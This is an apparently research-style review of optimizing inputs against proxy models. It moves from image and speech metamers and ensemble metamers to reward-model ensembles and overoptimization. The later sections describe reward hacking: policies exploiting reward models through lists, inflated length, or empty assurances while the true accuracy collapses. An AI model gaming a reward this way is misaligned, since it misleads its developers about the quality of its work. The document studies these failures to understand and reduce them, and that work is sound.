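Feather and colleagues chose 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as bear, chair and truck. For each photograph, they searched for metamers, images that produce nearly the same activations as the photograph, at successive layers of ten image networks. Five of the networks had trained on ImageNet and five on larger datasets. Each search ran for 24,000 steps. They kept a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's much better than chance and the network put both images in the same category.

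About 20 people took part in each experiment. They saw an image for 300 milliseconds, then a flash of noise, and chose one of the 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. In an earlier laboratory pilot, people got about 89% of ordinary photographs right, and the online participants did at least as well.

Metamers from the early layers still resembled the original photographs, and people could recognize them. People's accuracy fell for metamers from later layers and was near chance for those from the last layers, although the networks recognized the same images about as well as the photographs. Many of the late-layer metamers looked like noise. People's answers for them showed no reliable pattern, so the images don't seem to have resembled the wrong thing either.

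Two networks trained to recognize speech gave much the same result. Participants heard a two-second clip and had to pick its middle word from 793 options. Late-layer metamers sounded like noise to them.

People also mostly couldn't recognize late-layer metamers from networks that had learned from images without labels, so training with labels was not the cause. Training networks on images with altered textures, which makes them rely more on shape, did not make their metamers easier to recognize either.

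Adversarial training made late-layer metamers easier to recognize in all the image networks Feather and colleagues tried, though never as easy as photographs. Training with random changes of the same size had no such benefit. The networks that best resisted adversarial changes did not reliably have the most recognizable metamers (across 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant). A feature that withstands small adversarial changes to a photograph may still fail when a search builds the whole image.

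Changing the architecture so that the network blurs its grid of values before shrinking it also helped. Image networks shrink this grid repeatedly, often by keeping only some of the positions. Suppose a row of pixels alternates between white and black (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0) and the network keeps every second one. The result is 1, 1, 1, the same as for solid white, so later layers receive the same input for stripes as for a white patch. Engineers call this *aliasing*. Blurring first turns the stripes gray, which keeps them distinct from white.

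Feather and colleagues compared two versions of AlexNet that resisted adversarial changes about equally well. One blurs before shrinking, and the other has an opening stage modeled on the brain's visual cortex. The blurring version had much more recognizable metamers, mainly in the intermediate layers. Some of what a search exploits therefore comes from a fixable engineering choice, shrinking without blurring first.

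### Why the researchers left out image priors

Feather and colleagues searched without an *image prior*, meaning any restriction that makes optimized images look more natural. They wanted to find out what the network itself ignores, and a prior would have hidden some of that.

To test the effect of a prior, they added a smoothness penalty to some of the AlexNet searches. People recognized more of the resulting metamers, but fewer than those from an adversarially trained AlexNet, and far fewer than photographs. The penalty also made the activations harder to match. At its strongest setting, only 2 of 400 metamers for one early layer passed the checks.

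The choice of prior also affects comparisons between networks and people. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) found that the prior made a significant difference to measured shared invariance, while the starting image did not. This is another reason to use the same restrictions when searching for shared and model-specific features.

### Do other networks fail where people fail?

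Feather and colleagues then gave each network's metamers to all the other networks. Other image networks generally did not recognize the late-layer metamers of a standard ResNet50, even though several of them had the same architecture. They recognized the metamers of adversarially trained ResNet50s significantly better. Feather and colleagues conclude that adversarial training removes invariances specific to one network. If it had replaced them with new ones that were just as specific, other networks would not have recognized the metamers any better.

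If a network accepts a metamer that people reject, the error is probably specific to that network when the other networks also reject the metamer, and shared when they all accept it.

The results mostly fit the first case. For each layer of each network, Feather and colleagues compared how often people recognized its metamers with how often other networks did. The two rates were strongly correlated across 219 layers of image networks and 144 layers of speech networks. They suggest using a set of other networks to screen new models before testing them on people.

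Some of that correlation must come from layer depth. Early-layer metamers look like the original photographs, so almost any observer will recognize them, while late-layer metamers are hard for everyone. The correlation could therefore be strong across all layers but weaker among metamers from a single layer. It is also based on averages, so it doesn't show whether a particular image that fools several networks would fool a person too. Adversarial training provides better evidence, because it made metamers more recognizable to both people and other networks while the architecture stayed the same.

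A shared design can increase transfer, and this may have happened with the speech networks. Metamers from the standard speech network transferred better than those from the comparable image network. Feather and colleagues think this may be because all their speech networks start with the same fixed stage, which imitates the inner ear. Any detail of the sound that this stage discards is lost to all of them. If they are right, some of the agreement between the networks comes from a stage the researchers built in, and that agreement would persist even if the discarded detail mattered to people.

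The type of search also matters. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) compared metamers with images from a gradient-free search that also looks for changes a network ignores. For the late layers of standard networks, other networks recognized the gradient-free images far more often than the metamers. The gradient-free images were also farther from the original photographs, so the size of the change doesn't explain why metamers are harder to recognize. Perhaps gradient searches easily find fine pixel patterns that only one network responds to, while gradient-free searches rarely find them. The finding that single-network searches mostly exploit model-specific errors may therefore hold mainly for gradient searches with free control of the pixels.

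### From whole layers to individual features

If most of the exploited errors are specific to one network, a search against several networks at once should find fewer of them. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that metamers optimized this way are easier to recognize, which supports the aggregation claim. The evidence is less encouraging for the selection claim, which is about optimizing a shared feature in a single network.

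Inversion matches a whole layer at once. If the match is close, every neuron in that layer has roughly the activation it had for the photograph, whether or not it has a counterpart in other networks. Suppose the photograph shows a dog, and the layer contains a dog neuron that closely matches a dog neuron in five other networks. Despite being shared, that neuron will activate about as strongly for the metamer as for the photograph, even though people can't tell the metamer from noise.

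This argument is strongest for the category outputs, the most widely shared features in these networks. Feather and colleagues also matched the final layer, and those metamers kept the photograph's label while people's accuracy was near chance. The argument is weaker for features such as edges or colors. An image can contain the right edges and still not look like a dog, so asking people for the category doesn't measure an edge detector's target score.

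Shared features have spurious solutions even at ordinary activation levels, at least when a search can set every pixel. These solutions could still be fewer or take longer to find than those for model-specific features. The metamer experiments don't show whether this is true, because they held all the features in a layer to their natural values at once. Comparing the two kinds would require matching only the shared features of a layer, then only an equally large and equally selective set of model-specific ones, and asking people which images they could recognize, which none of these studies did.

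## Inputs optimized against several models or their shared neurons

Other networks seem to recognize images more often when the images are optimized against several networks at once. But optimizing against a single network can have a similar effect if the image is built from coarse and fine layers, so it is hard to tell how much agreement between networks contributes.

### Ensemble metamers

*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports the image experiment that comes closest to testing the aggregation claim. Other networks rarely recognize late-layer metamers made from a single network. The paper claims that optimizing metamers against several networks makes them more recognizable, because the search then favors features that all the networks require for their task over features peculiar to each one.

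The search starts from an almost uniform gray image and takes ten steps toward matching the first network's activations for a photograph. It then takes ten steps for each of the other networks in turn, and runs this full round 4,000 times. With small steps, this is close to following the average of the networks' gradients. The paper lists 40,000 steps in total, but 4,000 rounds of ten steps per network would be 40,000 steps for each network. If the experiments worked that way, the search with four networks was four times as long as the search with one.

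The paper ran this search with six sets of networks, at 20%, 50% and 80% of each network's depth. Some sets contained convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, and others contained transformers, which cut the image into patches and relate every patch to every other. The robust networks had extra training to resist altered images, usually adversarial training.

| Networks optimized against | Appearance of late-layer metamers | Recognition by other networks |
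|---|---|---|
| VGG19 (convolutional) | Unrecognizable | Poor |
| ViT-B (transformer) | Unrecognizable | Poor |
| ConvNeXt-B, AlexNet, ResNet50, ResNet18 (convolutional) | Recognizable, some noise | Good |
| Robust ConvNeXt-B, AlexNet, ResNet18 | Clear, with a checkerboard pattern | Good |
| DeiT-S, ViT-B, Swin-B, XCiT-S (transformers) | Unnatural | Poor |
| Robust versions of the same four transformers | Natural | Poor |

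The paper scored each metamer using the networks, about 25 from a pool of 31, that had not been used to make it. The score is how often these networks gave the metamer the same label as the networks used to make it. Scores averaged 0.477 for early layers, 0.547 for middle layers and 0.419 for late layers. Late-layer metamers in most earlier experiments had scored below 0.2.

The score appears to have doubled, but the paper doesn't say whether the 0.419 covers all the sets of networks or only the successful ones. The score also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.237.

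For convolutional networks, the comparison between one network and several also changes the architecture, because the single network, VGG19, isn't in either convolutional set. A better control would be metamers made separately from ConvNeXt-B, AlexNet, ResNet50 and ResNet18. The transformer comparison is cleaner, because ViT-B belongs to the ordinary transformer set, but the ensemble of those transformers didn't produce good late-layer metamers.

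The scoring pool is also mostly convolutional, with 22 convolutional networks and only eight transformers among its 31 networks. A quirk common to convolutional networks would therefore raise the scores of the convolutional sets, while the transformers' metamers were scored mostly by a different kind of network. This could explain part of the gap between the two architectures.

The paper describes some of the images as recognizable to people, based on example pictures and nine automatic measures of image quality. It includes no recognition test, and nobody outside the research team judged the images. Nearly all the networks in the pool were trained on ImageNet, so an error they all share would count as a success.

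A further experiment used 100 random sets of two to ten networks, both robust and ordinary, to make middle-layer metamers for 80 photographs. The average score was 0.751. The paper then compared the scores of sets with and without each network. The three largest differences, between 0.08 and 0.12, were all for robust networks (a Swin-B, a ViT-B and a Wide ResNet-50). Each network appeared in only about 20 sets, so differences below roughly 0.05 could easily be due to chance, and most were smaller than that. Including an untrained network with random weights made a difference of less than 0.01.

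So the choice of networks matters. Feather and colleagues found that robust networks produce more recognizable metamers even when used alone. The robust Swin-B and ViT-B helped most in these mixed sets, but a set of only robust transformers scored poorly. That suggests mixing architectures helps, though the lopsided pool could again be part of the reason.

### Building the image from coarse and fine layers

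An image prior can produce similar improvements without a second network. In Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, the search writes the image as a sum of layers:

x = P₁ + P₂ + … + P₂₂₄

P₁ is a single pixel, P₂ is a 2 by 2 grid, and so on up to the full 224 by 224. The method enlarges every layer to full size before adding them, and the search adjusts all the layers at once. The finest layer alone could produce any image, so including the coarser ones changes only which images the search reaches first.

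A four-pixel example shows part of the reason. Suppose the gradient for a row of pixels is (1.5, −0.5, 1.5, −0.5), which is a uniform brightening of 0.5 plus an alternating pattern of +1 and −1. An ordinary search builds up the alternating pattern twice as fast as the overall brightness. Suppose the search also has one coarse variable that brightens all four pixels together. Its gradient is the sum of the four pixel gradients, 2, so each step brightens every pixel by another 2 units. Overall brightness then grows by 2.5 units per step, while the alternating pattern still grows by 1.

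Fort and Lakshminarayanan also shift the image randomly and add pixel noise at every step, so that a pattern that works only in one exact position helps little. They demonstrate this on CLIP, a network trained to give a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers, by optimizing an image to match a caption describing a beautiful photo of the University of Cambridge. Optimizing the pixels directly gave noise. Adding pixel noise gave hints of structure, adding shifts gave the shapes of buildings, and adding the coarse layers gave a clear picture. Because this example uses one caption and adds the ingredients in one order, it doesn't measure how much each contributes.

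*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) comes closer to comparing the prior with an ensemble. Fort and Whitaker averaged the gradients of three CLIP models with the same architecture but different training data, and used 32 randomly shifted, noisy copies of the image at each step. In their examples, optimizing the pixels directly produced noise. Using an ensemble with shifted, noisy copies produced some structure but no coherent scene, and adding the coarse layers produced a natural-looking picture. They report that the three-model ensemble improved quality only marginally and that one model was enough.

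This is some evidence, though not strong, against giving ensembles most of the credit. Fort and Whitaker give no recognition scores for the comparison, and the middle picture adds the ensemble, the shifts and the noise all at once. Three models with the same architecture may also share many errors, which would make them equivalent to fewer than three independent models. The ensemble might matter more when the search can set every pixel freely. If the fine patterns that fool one network are mostly specific to it, averaging and coarse layers both suppress them, so whichever is added second has less left to suppress.

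Some CLIP models made particularly bad images, and Fort and Whitaker could not identify why. This is another problem for any experiment that uses a single example to represent "one network", as the metamer study does with VGG19.

One kind of spurious solution persisted despite both the prior and averaging over three models. CLIP also responds to written words, so searching for an image that matches a caption tends to produce a picture with the caption's words in it. Fort and Whitaker suppress this by steering the search away from the phrase "Optical Character Recognition". If the goal is a picture of what the caption describes, responding to the words looks like an error the models share.

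### How well single-network images transfer

If most exploitable patterns are specific to one network, a good prior should let images optimized against one network work on others. Cazenavette, Torralba and Sitzmann (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models*, found that it often does. They looked for a set of synthetic images, one per category, that could replace a whole training set. They adjusted the images so that training a simple classifier on one network's activations would change the classifier's weights in the same direction as real photographs would.

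With this objective alone, the images overfit the network that produced them and didn't give competitive results on others. Cazenavette and colleagues fixed this by using coarse and fine image layers, which they added gradually during the search, and by applying random crops, flips and noise. They then trained new classifiers on the images and tested them on real photographs. The table gives their accuracy on 100 ImageNet categories, with one training image per category.

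| Training images | CLIP | DINOv2 | EVA-02 | MoCo-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized against DINOv2 | 77.0% | 91.5% | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| Optimized against CLIP | 84.9% | 80.8% | 83.8% | 61.6% |
| Real photographs closest to each category's average | 77.1% | 86.9% | 80.9% | 77.7% |
| Random real photographs | 56.6% | 74.8% | 64.5% | 61.4% |

Images optimized against a single model, DINOv2, trained a better EVA-02 classifier than the most typical real photographs did, even though typicality was measured with EVA-02's own activations. Testing the classifier on real photographs also gives a better target score than having another network rate the images, although it measures how well the images train a classifier rather than whether people recognize them.

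Even with the prior, images optimized against CLIP were no better for MoCo-v3 than random photographs. Cazenavette and colleagues suggest that the two networks represent images too differently for the images to transfer. If so, similarity between networks still matters after a prior has removed the worst patterns, which mildly supports the idea that shared features are safer. But this result compares pairs of networks, and it doesn't show which features in DINOv2 made its images transfer.

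In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (January 2026), Wybitul, Rando and colleagues used Direct Ascent Synthesis because images from an unrestricted search transfer poorly. Their model was Gemma 3 4B, a language model that also accepts images. For a word such as "Jupiter", they found the corresponding direction in one layer's activations and searched for an image whose activations pointed the same way. They then asked GPT-5, which was not used in the search, to name what the image showed, telling it only a category such as "animal".

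When layer 1 was the target, GPT-5 named more than half of the animals and about 70% of the seasons (random guessing would give 25%). At layers 15 and 20, recognition fell sharply in nearly every category where it had been high, although the search still used coarse layers, shifts and noise. Recognition did not drop sharply for the animal images for another model, InternVL 3 8B.

Wybitul and colleagues compared Gemma's directions for "apple" and "orange" with 200 photographs of the fruits and 100 images of white noise. In the middle layers, both directions were closer to the noise than to the photographs. There is therefore no reason to expect that maximizing either direction would produce fruit, and a prior can't fix that. An experimenter could catch this failure with ordinary images before running any search.

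GPT-5's answers also show why a held-out model can't replace human judges. Wybitul and colleagues say that people would not easily recognize many of the images GPT-5 named correctly. Many images also contained written words describing the concept, which GPT-5 could have read to identify it.

### Natural-looking images and weak searches

Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that if images optimized against a classifier look meaningful to people, the classifier will also resist adversarial changes. They built a classifier that takes in several resolutions of each image at once and combines predictions from several of its own layers. Their combining rule, CrossMax, is meant to be an "anti-Goodhart ensemble". It makes three changes to the table of scores:

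1. Subtract each predictor's highest score from all of its scores.
2. Subtract each category's highest remaining score across the predictors.
3. For each category, take the median of what is left, or the third-highest value when combining layers of one network.

The classifier is designed to keep one badly fooled predictor from deciding its answer. Images optimized against it from a gray start resembled the target category. In two published examples, an apple and a girl, two other classifiers gave the image the right label or a close one, such as "woman" for the girl. When images were optimized against either of those two classifiers, only the classifier used to produce them labeled them as the target.

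The classifier was much less resistant to small adversarial changes than a standard attack had suggested. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that CrossMax and the random noise made the gradient unreliable for finding images the classifier gets wrong. They instead optimized images against a version that used a plain average in place of CrossMax, averaged the gradient over many random versions of the input, and then tested the resulting images on the original classifier. With each pixel allowed to change by at most 8/255 of the brightness range, the classifier's accuracy was 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100, compared with 62% and 48% under the standard attack.

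Some of their images were interpretable, such as a cat altered to look more like a dog, but others were not. Natural-looking results from one search therefore don't show that a classifier lacks spurious solutions. A feature can also seem to withstand optimization because the search optimizes it poorly. For example, shared features could look safer than model-specific ones just because they had less useful gradients.

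Fort and Lakshminarayanan also tested ordinary ensembles of ten ResNet18s, all fine-tuned from an ImageNet network. Averaging the ten networks' scores made the ensemble more resistant than a single network at every attack strength they tried, but its accuracy still fell to about zero at the standard limit of 8/255.

### Searches guided by shared neurons

All of these searches used whole layers or outputs, but *Rosetta Neurons* includes one that uses matched neurons directly. It tries to reproduce a given photograph with StyleGAN-XL, an image generator trained on ImageNet. The generator's weights stay fixed, and the search adjusts only the list of numbers that the generator turns into a picture.

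The baseline search minimizes a perceptual loss, which measures how differently a network responds to the photograph and the generated picture. The guided version adds a term that rewards neurons in the generator for activating in the same parts of the picture as their matched neurons in a recognition network do for the photograph. The results below are averages over 5,000 ImageNet photographs.

| Guidance added to the baseline | PSNR (higher is better) | SSIM (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) |
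|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.99 | 0.340 | 0.48 |
| Matches with DINO | 15.06 | 0.360 | 0.45 |
| Matches with CLIP | 15.20 | 0.362 | 0.44 |
| Matches with all five recognition networks | 15.42 | 0.365 | 0.46 |

PSNR measures pixel error on a logarithmic scale, so the rise from 13.99 to 15.42 means about 28% less squared error. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure. LPIPS uses a network's activations to approximate how different two pictures look to people, and it improved only from 0.48 to 0.46 with all the matches.

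The most widely shared neurons (last row) gave the lowest pixel error but a worse LPIPS than neurons matched with either DINO or CLIP alone. More sharing didn't consistently improve the guidance, though the number of neurons probably changed too.

Sharing may explain little of the improvement over the baseline. The guided search also uses activations from DINO, CLIP or all five networks, which give it more information about the photograph. The paper suggests that the extra term helps by acting directly on the generator's early layers and constraining the layout, which keeps the search away from poor solutions. Neurons shared by fewer networks might do that just as well.

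No version of the experiment used unshared neurons. Adding one isn't simple, because an unshared generator neuron has no matching neuron in the recognition network to supply a target pattern. One could instead predict its activation from a weighted sum of many recognition-network neurons, provided that the prediction was about as accurate as the matches between shared neurons. The generator also acts as a strong image prior, so even a version with unshared neurons might produce few spurious solutions.

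In another of the paper's examples, the generator used sketches and cartoons as guides and produced realistic pictures with a similar layout and pose, so at least some matches still work on inputs unlike those used to find them. The researchers also optimized pictures for a single matched pair of neurons from several random starts. The results showed that the neurons responded to the color red, although the original picture could have suggested that they detected hats. An experimenter can therefore be wrong about what even a well-matched neuron detects.

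### Testing optimized images on real neurons

In neuroscience, researchers can use a network's prediction of a neuron's response as the proxy score and the neuron's actual response as the target score. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, showed 5,100 photographs to mice and recorded thousands of neurons in the visual cortex. Overnight, they trained four networks with the same architecture and different starting weights to predict each neuron's response. They then optimized images against the average of the four predictions, and the next day they showed the mice those images and recorded the same neurons.

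For each neuron, Ding and colleagues made one image with the highest predicted response they could find. They also made 20 images that differed from each other as much as possible while keeping at least 85% of that predicted response. Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the varied images produced 75% of the response to the best image, below the predicted 85% or more. For both kinds of image, predicted and observed responses had a median correlation of about 0.75.

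Only 0.006% of 41 million patches from real photographs had a predicted response as high as the varied images. Closeness to the best image doesn't explain the result, because other images at least as close to it in pixel terms produced much weaker responses. A learned score can therefore remain useful well beyond the range of typical inputs.

However, the 75% figure is a ratio between responses to two kinds of optimized image, so it would not change if the networks overestimated both by the same proportion. Ding and colleagues also restricted the search by blurring the gradient at each step and fixing the image's average brightness and contrast. They chose neurons with reliable responses that the networks predicted reasonably well.

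*Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* cites several other experiments with similar success, in which images with the highest predicted response strongly activated neurons in mice and macaques. Researchers have rarely tested images predicted to produce the weakest response. For neurons that seldom respond, the paper's own models could identify a strongly activating image among ordinary test images, but they were poor at identifying weakly activating ones.

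None of this tests the selection claim, because training gave all four networks an output for every recorded neuron. The experiment could have tested the aggregation claim, but Ding and colleagues compared varied images generated from one of the networks with the ensemble's images only by computer. It therefore doesn't show how much of the success came from averaging.

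## Answers optimized against ensembles of reward models

Most evidence on combining models comes from text, where developers optimize answers against reward models, which predict the answers people prefer. Averaging several reward models usually produces better answers than using one, and it helps more when the models have less in common. But a long enough search can still find answers that every model in the ensemble overrates.

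All the experiments below combine the overall scores of several reward models. None selects features inside a reward model based on whether other models share them, so the experiments provide evidence about the aggregation claim but not the selection claim.

### Replacing people with a stronger model

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model that has already gone through *pretraining*, which means learning to predict a large body of text. They replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, then *fine-tune* the network (train it further) on pairs of answers that people have compared. If answers A and B score r_A and r_B, the model predicts that people will prefer A with probability

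1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

so a lead of one point means a 73% chance. Only the difference matters. A model that adds five points to every answer to a question makes exactly the same predictions. This does no harm when someone averages several models' scores, but it would distort a rule that takes the lowest score or the median.

To measure how much optimization a reward model can withstand, researchers need target scores for far more answers than people can rate. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model, called a *gold model*, in place of people. It had 6 billion parameters and labeled the better answer in 100,000 pairs, which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Because the gold model can score any answer, they could plot the target score at every stage of a search for answers that one of the small models scored highly.

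For best-of-K searches, the gold score followed the curve

gold score = d(α − βd), with d = √(log K − (K−1)/K)

Here d measures how far the search has moved the answers from the language model's usual output, and α and β are constants fitted for each small model. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls, which researchers call *overoptimization*. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak comes at about 1,400 candidates. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their gold scores fell more slowly. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using searches with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

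*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still uses this design, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion.

This design's main weakness is that any mistake the gold model makes counts as correct, so it can hide errors the gold model shares with the small models. Gao and colleagues warn that their results may not transfer to real preferences, because reward models are substantially correlated with each other.

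The choice of gold model can also matter a lot. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families, either of which could have served as the gold model. The models' rankings of the same answers correlated at 0.42 on math problems but at −0.21 on open-ended questions, where they tended to prefer opposite answers.

### Fine-tuning one model five times

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of whether ensembles prevent overoptimization in language models, and it used the gold-model design. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, and the reward models in the main experiments had 44 million. Each ensemble came from fine-tuning the same pretrained model five times on the same data, changing only the random starting weights of the last layer and the order of the examples.

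They compared three ways to combine the scores:

- *Mean*: average the five scores.
- *Worst-case*: take the lowest of the five.
- *Uncertainty-weighted*: take the mean and subtract λ times the variance between the five scores.

Suppose all five models give answer A a score of 2, while answer B gets 6 from one model and 1.5 from each of the others. B wins under the mean, 2.4 to 2, but A wins under the worst-case rule, 2 to 1.5. A also wins under the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 0.5, because B's variance of 3.24 lowers its score to 0.78. A single faulty model can therefore decide the result under the mean but not under the other two rules. None of the rules helps if all five models give a bad answer a 6.

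In best-of-K searches with up to 12,500 candidates, the ensembles ended with gold scores about 30% higher than the average single reward model. When Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the gold model's labels to imitate how often human raters disagree, the improvement was as much as 75%. The gold score did not fall with the worst-case or uncertainty-weighted rule, whether or not labels were flipped, but it did fall with the mean when they were.

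*Reinforcement learning* was a harder test. It changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, and it can move much further from ordinary answers than best-of-K does. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules reduced overoptimization, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times larger, and it noticeably lowered the final gold score.

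With noisy labels, the variance between the five models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when reinforcement learning maximized their mean, but only by about 20% under uncertainty weighting. This suggests that maximizing the mean favored answers that only some of the models overrated, so at least part of what it exploited was model-specific error.

These results are encouraging, but the five models had nearly everything in common, and the gold-model design would miss any error they shared with the gold model. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reduces reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task well) when the reward models are independent draws from one distribution, such as repeated training runs. Five fine-tuning runs meet that condition, but they may still share a bias because they started from the same pretrained model.

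### Changing the pretraining

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this directly by varying how much the reward models had in common. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and which part of the same text collection the model saw. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per size for each task. Most experiments used real human preferences on summaries of Reddit posts or replies from a chat assistant.

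The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. At the largest size, they agreed with people about 71% of the time on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But they often disagreed on optimized answers. When two of these models each picked the best of 64 summaries, they chose the same one 43% of the time if they shared their pretraining and 26% if they did not. During reinforcement learning, the models' rankings of new summaries also grew less similar, especially between models with different pretraining.

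Best-of-64 raised the average summary's score by 2.21 points according to the reward model that chose the summaries. The gain was 89% as large when measured by other models fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy, and 76% as large when measured by models from different copies. So about 11% of the apparent gain came from quirks of a single fine-tuning run, and another 13% came from quirks that runs on the same pretrained copy tended to share. The remaining 76% may not all be real improvement, because it includes any error common to all 25 models.

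As expected, an ensemble of models with different pretraining canceled more errors. Eisenstein and colleagues judged the results with T5-XXL, a larger reward model of the same design.

The table gives the share of posts where it preferred the best of 64 summaries to an ordinary one. The ensembles used the mean.

| Reward models used to choose | 220 million parameters | 770 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
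| One model | 68.5% | 79.2% | 85.3% |
| Five, same pretraining | 70.0% | 81.4% | 87.3% |
| Five, different pretraining | 72.1% | 85.0% | 90.0% |

At every size, changing the pretraining seed added at least as much as ensembling models with the same pretraining had. But a single 3-billion-parameter model did about as well as five 770-million-parameter models with different pretraining, so an ensemble is not obviously a better use of computing power than a bigger model. The gains were smaller for the chat assistant, where the figures at the largest size were 77.9% for one model, 80.5% for five with the same pretraining and 81.6% for five with different pretraining.

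The difference was clearer with reinforcement learning. With the 770-million-parameter models, Eisenstein and colleagues weakened the penalty for moving away from the original language model, which allows more optimization. The larger model's score for the summaries fell from 1.51 to 1.43 with one reward model, and from 1.66 to 1.56 with five that shared their pretraining. It rose from 1.85 to 2.04 with five that had different pretraining. But with the smallest reward models, the score fell in all three cases.

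The larger reward model was trained on the same human preference data as the small ones, so it could share their errors. As a check, Eisenstein and colleagues also had a separate language model, PaLM 2, compare the answers. PaLM 2 ranked the kinds of ensemble in much the same order, but its comparisons showed more overoptimization under reinforcement learning. This suggests that a judge that shares training data with the proxy can miss some of the overoptimization.

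Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the mean of the reward models' scores was usually the best way to combine them, or close to it, whereas Coste and colleagues had found that more cautious rules did better when labels were noisy. Each model's scores include an arbitrary constant, so before comparing rules, Eisenstein and colleagues added a training term that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero.

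*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely reason why shared pretraining matters so much. Christian and colleagues had reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma favored words about relationships, such as "love", while models built on Meta's Llama favored words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success". The difference appeared even when the preference data and fine-tuning were identical, and Christian and colleagues traced it to the pretrained models. Five reward models built on Llama would presumably all inherit Llama's preference, and averaging their scores would not remove it.

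Every reward model in these experiments learned to predict the same human preferences, so its score is a shared feature, much as a classifier's "pepper" output is. Yet optimizing a single model's score produced gains that only partly appeared in other models' scores. This result doesn't settle the selection claim, because the experiments had no model-specific feature for comparison. Eisenstein and colleagues have released all 15 pretrained models, which would suit such a comparison.

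### Flaws that every member rewarded

Even the ensembles with different pretraining rewarded some obvious flaws. Eisenstein and colleagues found these by comparing answers before and after reinforcement learning:

- The chat assistant began to answer in lists. About 8% of the answers in the human preference data were lists, whether people had preferred or rejected them, but the share rose to roughly 50% with the ensemble.
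- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and the longest stretch of text they had in common with the post also doubled.
- In a third task, which rewarded news summaries for being factually consistent with the article, the summaries became very short and left out numbers.

In each case, the ensemble erred about as much as its members did. For the news summaries, it also made little difference whether the members shared their pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the models learned the same easy strategy of making few claims, because a summary with few claims can contain only a few errors.

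The five pretrained models still had the same architecture, text collection and preference data, so any of these could have caused the shared flaws. A more demanding test would use models from different developers.

### Judges from different families

Afrin and Shihab tested five reward models from three families, with three built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. They had a small language model write 32 answers to each of 320 grade-school math problems, then ran best-of-K searches, with K from 2 to 32, using each of the 31 possible combinations of the reward models. Every combination scored the same answers, so differences between small and large ensembles could not come from luck in the candidate answers or from one favorable choice of reward models. They measured success by whether the final answer was correct, which required no gold model.

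The researchers used 200 of the problems for tuning and calibration and took the results from the other 120. Using all five judges together raised the share of selected answers that were correct by 0.028 (95% interval 0.003 to 0.058) compared with the average single judge, or about three more correct answers out of 120. The ensemble also reduced score inflation, the amount by which the proxy score overstated the answer's quality, by 0.107 (interval 0.080 to 0.139).

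The language model that wrote the answers got only about 3% of them right. With 32 candidates per problem, 44 of the 120 test problems had at least one correct answer, and the plain mean of the five judges picked one on only 12 of those. None of the five alternatives to the mean, including the minimum and a penalty for disagreement, picked correct answers reliably more often, but small differences would be hard to detect with so few successes.

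In an earlier audit in the same paper, four judges, two of them built on DeBERTa, were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. That estimate may be too low, because Afrin and Shihab measured the judges' errors against another reward model, whose own noise would look like error the judges shared.

Both audits suggest that averaging reduces score inflation more than it improves the choice of answer. In the earlier audit, using four judges instead of one cut the inflation by 33% for one answer-writing model and 46% for another, but the gap in quality between the chosen answer and the best available one shrank by only 10% and 16%. This fits the Gaussian calculation, in which averaging four networks also raised the winner's target score only slightly.

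A best-of-32 search is also fairly mild optimization. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) optimized much harder, training a 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 on grade-school math without showing it the correct answers. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. With Qwen3 as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions were by then full of empty assurances that the answer was the only logical one, or repetitions of it.

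Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the Qwen3 model itself, Llama 3.2, SmolLM3 and Mistral-Nemo. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training.

This is stronger evidence of shared error than it may seem, because averaging logarithms heavily penalizes a low score from any one evaluator. If three evaluators give a solution a 99% chance of being correct and the fourth gives it 1%, the combined reward is the same as if all four had given it 31%. A solution therefore needs high scores from nearly every evaluator to earn a high reward, and training produced wrong solutions that got them. However, the ensemble included the model being trained, so not all of its members were fixed.

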